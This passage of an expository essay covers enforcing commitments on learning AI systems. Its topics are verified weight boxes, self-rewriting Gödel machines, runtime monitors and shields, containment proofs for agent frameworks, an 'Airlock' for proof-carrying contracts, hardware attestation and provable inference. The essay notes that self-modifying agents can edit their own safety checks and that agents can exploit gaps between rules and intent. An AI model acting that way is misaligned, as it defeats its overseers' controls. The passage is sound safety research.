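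*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which a program must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The requirement is that the network's most probable move is safe in every position next to a hole. Where three of the four moves are safe, one can prove this by showing that their probabilities add up to more than three quarters. The unsafe move then has a probability of less than a quarter, and at least one safe move has more than a quarter.

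After training a network on one four-by-four lake, they trained it further on a second lake with holes in different places. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| What happened after the first lake | First lake: dangerous positions where the network chooses a safe move | First lake: crossings without a fall | Second lake: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% | 100% | 0% |
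| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Training with a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Training inside the proved box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The frozen network stayed safe but was useless on the second lake. With ordinary training, the network chose wrongly in 12% of dangerous positions but fell in 90% of crossings, because one wrong choice on its usual route is enough to make it fall. The penalty reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

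The guarantee covers only the first lake, so the network can still fall on the second. It also requires a complete list of the dangerous moves and a network that always plays its most probable move. The experiments used small grids. On an eight-by-eight lake, the boxed network did slightly worse on the new task than networks that trained freely, and a box may contain no good weights for a new task.

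This method is harder to use on large networks because interval bounds get looser with each layer. The weights in early layers can have only tiny intervals, and in a deep network those layers may be effectively frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only the last layer of ResNet18, a standard network for recognising photographs, after the first task. Their requirement was also about average accuracy, which they estimated from a sample, so even a perfect box would not have proved that the network would keep a commitment. If people add a requirement for each new task, the weights have to stay in the overlap of all the boxes, which leaves less and less room to learn.

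### Proving each new version

If nobody can find a useful box, developers can let the network train freely and verify each new version before it replaces the old one. Rechecking all 186 test problems for the collision-avoidance networks would take at most about six hours on one machine, and an AI agent took several hours to repair the xv6 proofs after a kernel change. Those delays are practical for a monthly release, but a network that updates its weights after every sale would spend nearly all its time waiting for verification.

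If the new version starts work before the check finishes, it runs without a proof until then. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that full revalidation is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long, or needs original data that is no longer available. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration lets developers of medical software plan updates in advance, but only if they can first show that the updates will be safe.

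### The Gödel machine

A program could also do the proving itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary method for its task and a proof search procedure. Its axioms describe the hardware, its initial code, its assumptions about its environment, and a utility function to maximise. The program switches to new code when it finds a proof that running that code now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search.

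Continuing to search includes the possibility of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof already accounts for that possibility. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. Consistency isn't quite enough, since consistent axioms can still be false, for instance about the hardware. Schmidhuber also points out that one such proof covers all the later rewrites the new code will lead to. The Löbian obstacle can prevent one proof from covering them when the new code will rely on proofs of its own.

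The theorem is about utility, and raising utility can conflict with keeping a commitment. Suppose the escrow program loses 1,000 units of utility whenever it pays early. A rewrite would gain 1 unit per sale through faster service but pay early once in 10,000 sales, which would lose 0.1 units per sale on average. A Gödel machine that could prove these figures would adopt the rewrite and give up its commitment. To prevent this, the designer would also have to require a proof that the rewrite preserves the commitment.

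*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent won't modify itself if it takes the effects into account and judges the future by its current utility function. The result assumes that the agent knows how its actions will change it. It also concerns only the agent's own motives, so it doesn't rule out changes made by an outside training procedure.

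### Tests in place of proofs

A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove beneficial, which rules out nearly all improvements to AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the underlying language model's training and on the task, and nobody can work this out from axioms.

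Their own system, a programming agent that rewrites its own code, replaces the proof with tests. The language model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, stays frozen. Each new version of the agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions go on to another 140. In 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent's success rate on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

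A new version can pass with any fault that 200 tasks don't reveal. The tests also measure only success at programming. A version that no longer asks for permission before deleting files may score just as well as one that does, and its descendants won't ask either. Zhang and colleagues warn that such losses could grow over generations if the benchmark misses properties like safety. Their system doesn't require each version to beat its parent, because a worse version can lead to a better one later.

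Zhang and colleagues kept the procedure for choosing and storing versions fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If a designer puts a safety check inside that procedure, the system can edit the check too.

### How small risks add up

If each update has a 0.1% chance of breaking a commitment that has survived so far, the commitment has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 updates and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

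As with a chain of successors, the total risk can stay small for ever if each update carries half the risk of the one before. If the first update carries a 0.5% risk, the risks add up to 1%, so the commitment has at least a 99% chance of lasting for ever, whether or not the failures are independent.

It soon becomes impossible to show by testing that the risks shrink this fast. Suppose each version handles a single sale before the next update. By the rule for clean trials, about 600 clean trials are needed to show with 95% confidence that the first version's risk is below 0.5%. Each time the risk halves, the number of trials needed doubles, so the 30th version would need more than 300 billion.

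It is much cheaper to reduce the chance that a test gives the wrong result. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change only if a statistical test shows that it improves a chosen score. Each test may use up part of a fixed error budget. If the tests are valid and the parts add up to no more than the budget, the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays within the budget too. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the formula

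δₖ = δ₀ / (Z k log²(k + 1))

for the k-th part, where δ₀ is the whole budget and Z is a constant that makes the parts add up to it. The first test gets about 61% of the budget. The thousandth gets about six millionths, far more than the 10⁻³⁰¹ that repeated halving would leave. The number of trials in such tests typically grows with the logarithm of 1/δₖ. With a budget of 1%, the thousandth test therefore needs only about three times as many trials as the first.

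This controls the risk of accepting a change that doesn't improve the score. A change can raise the average score and still cause an occasional early payment, so this control doesn't protect the commitment. The experiment with the Statistical Gödel Machine was also too short to show that the error rate stays within the budget over a long series of changes.

An invariant keeps the risk from accumulating with each update. If every update leaves the weights inside a box where the commitment has been proved to hold, the thousandth update is no more likely to break the commitment than the first. The proof may depend on a false assumption, but further updates don't make this more likely.

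### Can a program that rewrites itself still learn?

A program may lose any guarantee that it can learn from further examples, even if every change to it looks like an improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this happens.

Suppose a program sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d can sort any d + 1 different numbers in every possible way. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points it can sort in every possible way, which here is d + 1. If the program learns from 20 different numbers and can use polynomials of degree 19, it can fit these examples perfectly even if their classes are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next number correctly.

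According to a classic theorem, if a family of rules has a finite VC dimension, enough examples will very probably lead to a rule close to the best in the family, whatever the source of the examples. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source. Wang and colleagues apply this theorem to the combined family of all rules that a program could reach by rewriting itself. The guarantee survives if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. If a program raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves the fit, the degree may have no upper limit, although each step looks harmless.

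Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two tests, or "gates". First, the new version's error on a separate set of examples must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and ε is an allowance for chance differences between measured and true error. Second, the new version must belong to a family of limited capacity that people fixed in advance. Since ε allows for every rule in that family at once, the chance of being misled doesn't grow with the number of changes. If that chance is 1%, there is a 99% chance that every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. In that case, a program with an initial error of 20% and a margin of one percentage point can make at most 20 changes.

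The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, which is rarely true of a system in use. The program must also be unable to weaken the gates, and Wang and colleagues say they haven't fully solved this problem. Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average error, so it doesn't prove that the program will keep a commitment.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent changes itself without limit, people's corrections may eventually stop carrying over to new cases. This could happen, but the theorem shows only that the guarantee disappears. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very high-capacity networks often learn well without one.

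### Is lasting safety unprovable?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a proof of safety can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. If this were right, proved boxes could not work, because the network inside them keeps changing.

In this argument, self-modification is an update rule that takes a program's code and returns the code of its next version, and safety is some property of a program's input-output behaviour. The main theorem is that, for certain update rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update changes it from safe to unsafe or vice versa.

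If the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, then "the update leaves the status unchanged" is a property of the old version's behaviour. Some programs have this property and others lack it, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable.

This argument is valid, but ordinary training doesn't satisfy the condition that the new behaviour depends only on the old. For example, the network v × ReLU(wx) computes the same function with w = 1 and v = 1 as with w = 2 and v = 0.5. Suppose a training step raises the output at x = 1 by adding 0.1v to w and 0.1w to v. That output rises from 1 to 1.21 with the first pair of weights, and from 1 to 1.435 with the second.

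The theorem also assumes that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. This assumption excludes any rule that always preserves safety, so the theorem can't show that such rules don't exist.

Gumbau Mezquita then states as a corollary that even if we know the present version is safe, no procedure can decide whether the next one will be. An example from the same paper refutes this. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so deciding whether it is safe is trivial. The only undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is safe.

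For some other rules the corollary is true. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and the update produces a safe program only if the old version halts on input 1. We can't infer whether the old version halts on input 1 from the fact that it is safe, and no procedure can decide this for every program.

The tiny payment network is a counterexample to the claim that behaviour must stop changing. Its weight w can change for ever, which changes how it responds to a confirmation, but it never pays without one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the update rule avoids the theorem, though it rules out some self-improvement, but regards a restricted system as "narrow" rather than general. The conclusion about general AI therefore depends on defining a general system as one that is free to make any computable change, and someone who wants a system to keep a commitment has good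 reason not to allow that.

Another theorem in the paper, like Agarwal's example of the threshold θ, is a good argument against relying on tests but not against proof. If a checker tests each version on a finite set of inputs and approves it when none of them causes a failure, some series of unsafe versions will always be approved. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every checker that finishes in finite time, but a checker can read the weights instead of testing inputs. For the payment network, it only has to confirm after each update that b is at least 0.

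## Can a commitment be enforced on a learning system without proving anything about it?

A large language model is harder to check after every update than the tiny payment network, where one only has to look at b. But instead of letting its model make payments, the escrow service could have it send requests, such as "pay the seller in sale 4127", to a short ordinary program that holds the bank password. That program pays if a courier has confirmed delivery in that sale and refuses otherwise. It is an enforcement layer, meaning ordinary software that must approve each action of a learning system before it happens.

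To show that the service never pays early, we now need a proof only about the short program. The model's request is one of that program's inputs, and the proof has to cover every input, so it holds whether the requests come from a well-trained model, a badly trained one or a random number generator. Retraining the model can't invalidate the proof, because the weights don't appear in it.

### What a monitor can enforce

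Suppose a monitor can observe the steps a program has taken so far, but not its future steps, and can only halt the program before a forbidden step. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

The proof follows from how the monitor works. It observes only one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. The run may end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a situation that is acceptable only if something else happens later. And if the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, because every violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can repair it.

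In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide that service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop instead.

Monitors also cannot enforce confidentiality itself, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have published if the secret had been different. They enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "send no messages after reading a file". A monitor for this rule needs to track only whether the program has read a file, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

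A monitor that can only halt a program can't enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because any breach happens at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Halting would work if the limit were 60 steps of the program. Promises with deadlines, such as a refund due by noon on Friday, have the same problem. An observer can tell when the debtor has broken the promise, but to prevent the breach, a monitor would have to be able to pay the refund itself, not just halt the debtor.

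### Shielding

Refusing an action at the last moment can be too late. Suppose a car is 5 metres from a cliff, moves 3 metres per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step each time. If it keeps its speed for the next step, it will be 2 metres from the edge. Even braking as hard as possible, it would then travel another 2 + 1 = 3 metres and go over, so it has to brake now.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car near a cliff to explain why an enforcement layer must plan ahead. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, so it will sometimes try dangerous ones. A shield is a layer that blocks them. Before training, a computer works out the shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. It treats the surroundings as an opponent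 in a game and finds every state from which the program can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The shield permits only actions that keep the program within this set of states. For the car, these are the states where the distance to the cliff is at least v(v − 1)/2, where v is the speed.

The shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the program has made it. Either way, the guarantee holds from the first step of training, however badly the program has learned. But it holds only if the model of the program's surroundings includes everything they might do.

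When chance is involved, there may be no perfectly safe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the program takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is no higher than a chosen threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies.

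With a threshold above zero, this is no longer a commitment, and the threshold doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose an icy shortcut carries a 1% chance of a fall and otherwise brings the program back to where it started. The definition of risk assumes safe behaviour afterwards, so the shortcut's risk is 1% every time, and a shield with a 1% threshold always permits it. A program that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of falling.

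Often nobody knows the probabilities in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a shield that learns its model of the surroundings while the program trains, and compares it with a shield that has the true model from the start. The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times. In most environments, the two shields allowed about the same number of safety violations. In one example, rewards dropped when the shield first updated, after about 1,000 attempts, then recovered as the program adapted. This is good evidence that a learned model can be nearly as useful as a true one, though violations still occurred. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the model and obtains a guarantee that holds throughout training, but only with high confidence.

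### Containment verification

It would be hopeless to build a model like this of everything a language model might affect by sending emails and running tools. But we can still restrict its actions in the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns its output into steps such as reading a file or calling a tool. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework while assuming nothing about the language model.

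The model is represented in Dafny as a function with no code that can return any value of type Action. Programmers call this a "havoc" oracle. Dafny has no code to examine, so it accepts a proof only if the proof works for every possible action.

The proof compares an abstract version of the framework, which specifies what it may do, with an operating version, which describes how it does it. Dafny checks that the two start in matching states, and that whenever the operating version takes a step, the abstract version can take a matching step in response to the same action. It also checks that the abstract version always obeys the policy, and that a matching step of the operating version then obeys it too. By induction, every run of the operating version obeys the policy. A refused request counts as a step with no outside effect.

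Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. In their version, the model can choose among four kinds of action, and the proof establishes three rules:

- The framework reads files only inside a chosen folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It never exceeds a fixed number of steps.

Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, which is what runs. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the framework.

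The method works for conditions that are "boundary-enforceable", meaning that they refer only to the requested action, its details, the resulting event and the state of the system. "Never transfer money to an account that isn't on the list" qualifies, but requirements to be truthful or to avoid deception and manipulation don't, because they depend on what the words in a message mean. If the framework is allowed to send messages to buyers, the method won't block false ones.

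The guarantee also gets weaker as the approved actions get broader. If one of them is "run any command", a proof that the model can use only approved actions rules out very little. Even the PocketFlow rule about tools doesn't limit what the model does with an approved tool, so it could use a payment tool to pay any amount.

When Moon and Varshney applied the method to a program that searches documents, their standard template for safety rules had no field for the program's important actions. When the AI writing the specification could see the program's code, it left the nearest field empty, so a rule about that field was true but excluded nothing, much like the theorem about crashes in xv6. The specification still passed three checks meant to catch bad specifications. When the AI couldn't see the code, it used the field as a stand-in for the missing one, and the rule did exclude something.

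Enforcing a rule about a total requires a layer that tracks every action that counts toward it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but if both agents spend at once, the total is $105,000. If both must send their requests to one program that tracks the running total and handles requests in order, the program approves one and refuses the other.

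### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Someone has to write the rules by which a layer accepts or refuses requests. Rules that are too loose let harmful actions through, and rules that are too strict keep the system from doing its job. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposed giving part of this work to the AI agent. The parties write down the conditions that must remain true, and the agent has to prove that each action it requests preserves them. This is proof-carrying code applied to single actions instead of whole programs.

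A contract contains clauses, which must hold at every moment, and a goal, whose completion triggers payment. It also lists the tools the agent may use, each with a model that describes every state its use could lead to, including intermediate states. The contract specifies what the agent can see and how the arrangement ends if the goal isn't reached.

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the money, documents and passwords involved, and it is the agent's only way to act on the outside world. Either party can use signed evidence from the hardware to check which software the Airlock is running.

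When the agent requests a call to a tool, the Airlock works out the statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation. Let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, the call could lead from state s to state s′. The obligation is that for every state s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see,

- there is at least one s′ with D(s, s′), and
- every s′ with D(s, s′) satisfies the clauses.

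The second condition is the main requirement. Without the first, the agent could get approval for a call that the model doesn't describe at all, because a claim about "every s′" is true when there is no s′. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The agent supplies a proof in Lean, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof checker accepts it.

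The world may change while the agent is looking for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent chooses how many of these control steps its proof will allow for, and the proof must cover every state they could lead to. If more steps pass before the proof is ready, the request expires and the agent must start again from a newer view.

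Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever agent makes the requests. They use the usual invariant argument, in which the contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every control step and accepted call preserves them. In ordinary verification, every possible step is proved in advance to preserve the invariant, but here the proof for each of the agent's steps arrives just before the step. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified and that the models cover everything that can happen.

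The clauses must also be written so that the control routine can preserve them from any state that satisfies them. Suppose an agent may spend up to 1,000 euros on cloud computing, its jobs cost 10 euros a minute, and stopping them takes 3 minutes. The clause has to be "the bill plus the cost of stopping is at most 1,000 euros", which means the agent must start stopping the jobs by the time the bill reaches 970 euros. If the clause limited only the bill, the bill could reach 1,000 euros with the jobs still running and would then exceed the limit before anyone could stop them. This is the same problem as the car's stopping distance. The parties avoid writing a rule for each action, but they still have to do some of the planning that goes into a shield.

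### Booking a hotel

The main example in Ciliberto and colleagues is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, so the contract has these clauses:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros.
- Every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.

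No formula measures how good a hotel is, so the parties choose an AI model and a prompt when they sign, and agree to accept its ratings. The Airlock holds the passport, along with a separate 300-euro fee for the agency.

Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for the first night at 260 euros. The price is acceptable, but the hotel has no rating yet. The obligation is to prove that every hotel booked after the call has a rating of at least 7, which would be false if the booking succeeded. A sound checker can't accept a proof of a false statement, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. When it requests one again, it gets the same recorded 5.

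Next the agent asks for Hotel Aurora's rating, which is 8, and requests the first night there for up to 900 euros. Nothing is booked yet, so according to the tool's model, the call either leaves the commitments at 0 or raises them to 900 euros, both below the budget of 2,000. The rating is high enough, and the call doesn't send the passport anywhere. The agent writes a short proof of this, the checker accepts it and the Airlock books the room. The Airlock records the 900 euros before it sends the payment instruction, so a charge that arrives late is already counted in the budget. That leaves 1,100 euros for the other two nights.

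A simple rule such as "at most 600 euros a night" would also protect the budget, but it would refuse this booking, even though the total of 900 + 500 + 500 = 1,900 euros is within the limit. For this contract, a better rule is easy to find: approve a booking if the hotel's rating is at least 7 and the total would stay within 2,000 euros. An ordinary program can apply that rule and reach the same decisions without any proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible whenever the obligation is decidable and someone has worked out the rule.

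Proofs are more useful when the obligation is undecidable. Ciliberto and colleagues show that any safe rule that always reaches a decision must then refuse some calls whose obligations are true. An agent can still make one of those calls if it finds a proof of the obligation. This avoids the gatekeeper's problem of turning away harmless programs, but only when the agent can find a proof.

The passport clause works without any judgment about motives. While checking email, the agent finds a fraudulent message that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport at an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to send the passport, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't the consulate's.

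### Turning a promise to act into a payment or a refund

None of these clauses makes the agent arrange the trip. The agency's promise to do so is the kind of promise that Schneider's monitor can't enforce, and the Airlock can't make the agent work either. But it can control the 300 euros:

| What happens | What the Airlock does with the fee |
|---|---|
| The agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted | pays the agency |
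| The consulate refuses the visa | refunds the family |
| 30 days pass without a proof of completion | refunds the family |
| The conditions for starting the contract don't hold | returns the fee if it has received it |

The agent claims the fee by calling a tool whose obligation includes the goal. If it calls the tool while the visa is pending, the Airlock rejects the call. Once the visa has arrived, the same call succeeds, and the family cannot withhold payment.

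The deadline is also a clause, under which the contract can be open only during the 30 days. The control routine keeps this clause true by closing the contract while there is still enough time. A monitor that can only halt a program couldn't do this, but the Airlock can because it holds the money and acts even if the agent does nothing. The theorem guarantees that either the payment or the closing procedure with its refund begins by the deadline, but not that the bank completes the transfer.

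The commitment has changed from "I will arrange your trip" to "I will arrange your trip, or you will get your 300 euros back". Singh's metacommitments were also meant to prescribe a substitute for a broken promise, but the debtor had to provide it, whereas here the Airlock does. The substitute may still be worth much less than the promise. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked three nights, the family gets its 300 euros back but may have committed up to 2,000 euros to hotels it can't use.

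### Harm within the rules

An agent can satisfy every clause and still do harm, or at least do its job badly. The travel contract requires a hotel for each night but doesn't require the hotels to be in the same country. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a similar contract that doesn't require the flight and hotel dates to match. They warn that an agent trying to do as well as possible within the clauses will exploit the differences between the clauses and what the parties meant. They suggest that before the parties sign, other AI agents search for useless trips that satisfy the contract. This would probably catch many mistakes, but nobody can prove that it catches them all.

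Moon and Varshney emphasise that a more capable model can't weaken their guarantee. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action the model could request. But the protection people get in practice can still weaken, because a more capable model may be better at finding harmful things that the rules allow.

The biggest gap is still in checking what text says. A contract can control who receives a document, but not whether a message is honest. An AI model can judge such questions, but the guarantee then depends on that model's judgment. A terrible hotel could write its description to impress the model and get an 8, and the proof that the agent booked only hotels rated 7 or higher would still be correct.

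A layer can also be perfectly safe but useless, as an Airlock that refused every request would be, even though it would keep all three travel clauses. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want any evaluation to count completed tasks as well as violations. They haven't yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need in time, or how much computation the search takes. Simple contracts should need little, since the proofs for the travel bookings involve little more than comparing numbers, and AI agents have already proved thousands of much harder lemmas in Iris. Contracts with a lot of hidden information and many possible outcomes could need far more.

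### Whose commitment is it?

The escrow service's model alone isn't committed to waiting for the courier, because in some of its runs it outputs a request to pay early. The model and the layer together are committed, because no run of the combined system contains an early payment. As Moses points out, commitments depend on which runs are possible. If the owner connects the same model, with its weights unchanged, directly to a bank account, the commitment disappears.

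This is usually good enough for the buyer. If the service sends the message "I will not release the money until the goods arrive", the buyer needs the money to stay where it is until they do. The message can be true even if the model that wrote it outputs a request to pay the seller a second later, because the service can block the payment.

But a layer can enforce only commitments about actions that pass through it and that it can judge. It can't guarantee the buyer that the model's messages will be honest, so the model itself would have to be committed to honesty.

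The commitment also depends on who controls the layer, since an owner who can replace it at any time can end the commitment. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest letting a third party that both sides trust run the Airlock. If the travel agency could change the Airlock's software during the 30 days, the family would be relying on the agency's word again.

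## How does anyone know that the proved program is the one acting in the world?

Suppose the escrow service publishes the code of its enforcement layer, with a correct proof that the layer never pays before a courier confirms delivery. A buyer who has checked the proof can still lose the money in three ways. The service may run different code, or run the published code from a state the proof doesn't cover. The service may run the right code, but something between the computer and the bank changes what happens. Or the program may do what the theorem describes, but the theorem's assumptions about the world are false.

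### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software is running on it. Details vary between manufacturers, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and certifies the matching public key, which lets anyone check the processor's signatures but not make them.
2. When the escrow program loads into a protected part of memory, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code and initial data. Changing a single bit would change the fingerprint.
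3. The program creates its own pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory.
4. The buyer sends a fresh random number.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number and the program's public key.
6. The buyer checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the new one (otherwise the report could be an old one), and compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published code.

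The buyer can then use the program's public key to check that later messages come from it.

The fingerprint is of machine code, so a buyer with a proof about the source code also needs either a proof that covers the machine code, as seL4 has in some configurations, or a compiler they trust.

The fingerprint also describes only the program's starting state. That is usually enough, because an invariant stays true in all later states. But many programs keep records on an ordinary disk so that the records survive a power cut. Encryption and signatures can stop the owner from editing such a file, but not from replacing it with an older copy. If the owner restores a record from an earlier sale in which *arrived* is 1, the program can again pay too soon. To detect an old record, the program needs a counter in trusted hardware that only goes up.

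### Trusting the chip and its owner

Attestation adds little to a program's running time, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that users have to trust the hardware vendor and its implementation of the protected area. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that isn't in any real chip. Someone who extracts a real chip's key can sign a false report about any software.

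Secure hardware has failed repeatedly. In 2024 researchers disclosed Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006 that let attackers install software almost nobody could remove. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro mentions both Sinkclose and Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in some rows of memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. Rowhammer can change a program's state without executing any instruction that the proof describes. In 2025 academic researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

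Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against such physical attacks. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the stated protection for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, doesn't cover sophisticated ones. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, since the parties check the program that runs rather than who runs it. That is too optimistic with current hardware, because a host with a motive to cheat can open the machine and attack it physically.

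Rival states may not trust each other's chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest installing special verification hardware in data centres and using a data centre that both sides have inspected. They judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations but could after five years of serious effort.

Attestation is already useful in less hostile settings. Anthropic is developing a system in which users' encrypted data becomes readable only on servers that have passed attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks technically feasible and commercially useful. An auditor could then tell whether a company is running the model that outsiders tested or a modified one.

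### Proving that a model produced an output

A user who gets a reply from a language model can't tell whether it came from the advertised model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the user can detect both without trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint that prevents later changes. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produced that text from that prompt.

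Most of a network's work consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets someone check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the provider states that 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. The formula f(X, Y) = 3 + X − 2Y gives these four numbers when X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the provider has committed to it. The check then takes three steps:

1. The provider sends a formula for f(X, 0) + f(X, 1), which is 4 + 2X. The checker confirms that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 10.
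2. The checker picks a random X, say 5, where the formula gives 14. The provider sends a formula for f(5, Y), which is 8 − 2Y, and the checker confirms that its values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 14.
3. The checker picks a random Y, say 7, where this formula gives −6. The provider opens the commitment at that one point, showing that f(5, 7) is indeed −6.

If the provider had stated a total of 11, it would have had to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random X the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. The provider must then justify another false sum, and eventually a false value at a point it has committed to. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

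Real systems use remainders modulo a large prime and draw the random numbers from an enormous range. The provider usually computes these numbers from a hash (a fingerprint) of everything sent so far, so anyone can check the finished proof later. Unlike a proof in Lean, such a proof leaves a tiny chance of error and depends on cryptographic assumptions. Solberg's (2026) security analysis in *Sable* gives an error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive form of the proof.

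These proofs have become much cheaper. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best available methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing a 2024 system called zkLLM. By November, Solberg's system, Sable, took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proved. For Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The table uses figures from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues, for different hardware and conditions, so the comparison is rough:

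| System | Model | Proving time per token processed | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 0.023 seconds | no |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | yes |

At public computing prices, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable for a payment or a medical question, though probably not for every casual chat. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable suits models whose weights are already public, because its proofs would gradually reveal secret weights. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes, but by default each covers only one token, the most probable next one after a given text.

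Because different machines can round differently, both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and their proofs apply only to that version. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of one model had the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A safety test of the original is therefore only indirect evidence about the version that the provider proves it ran.

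Cryptographic proofs can also cover learning. If a network is proved to keep its commitment while its weights stay inside a box, the guarantee holds only if the program moves stray weights back after each update. A cryptographic proof could show that it did. But Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

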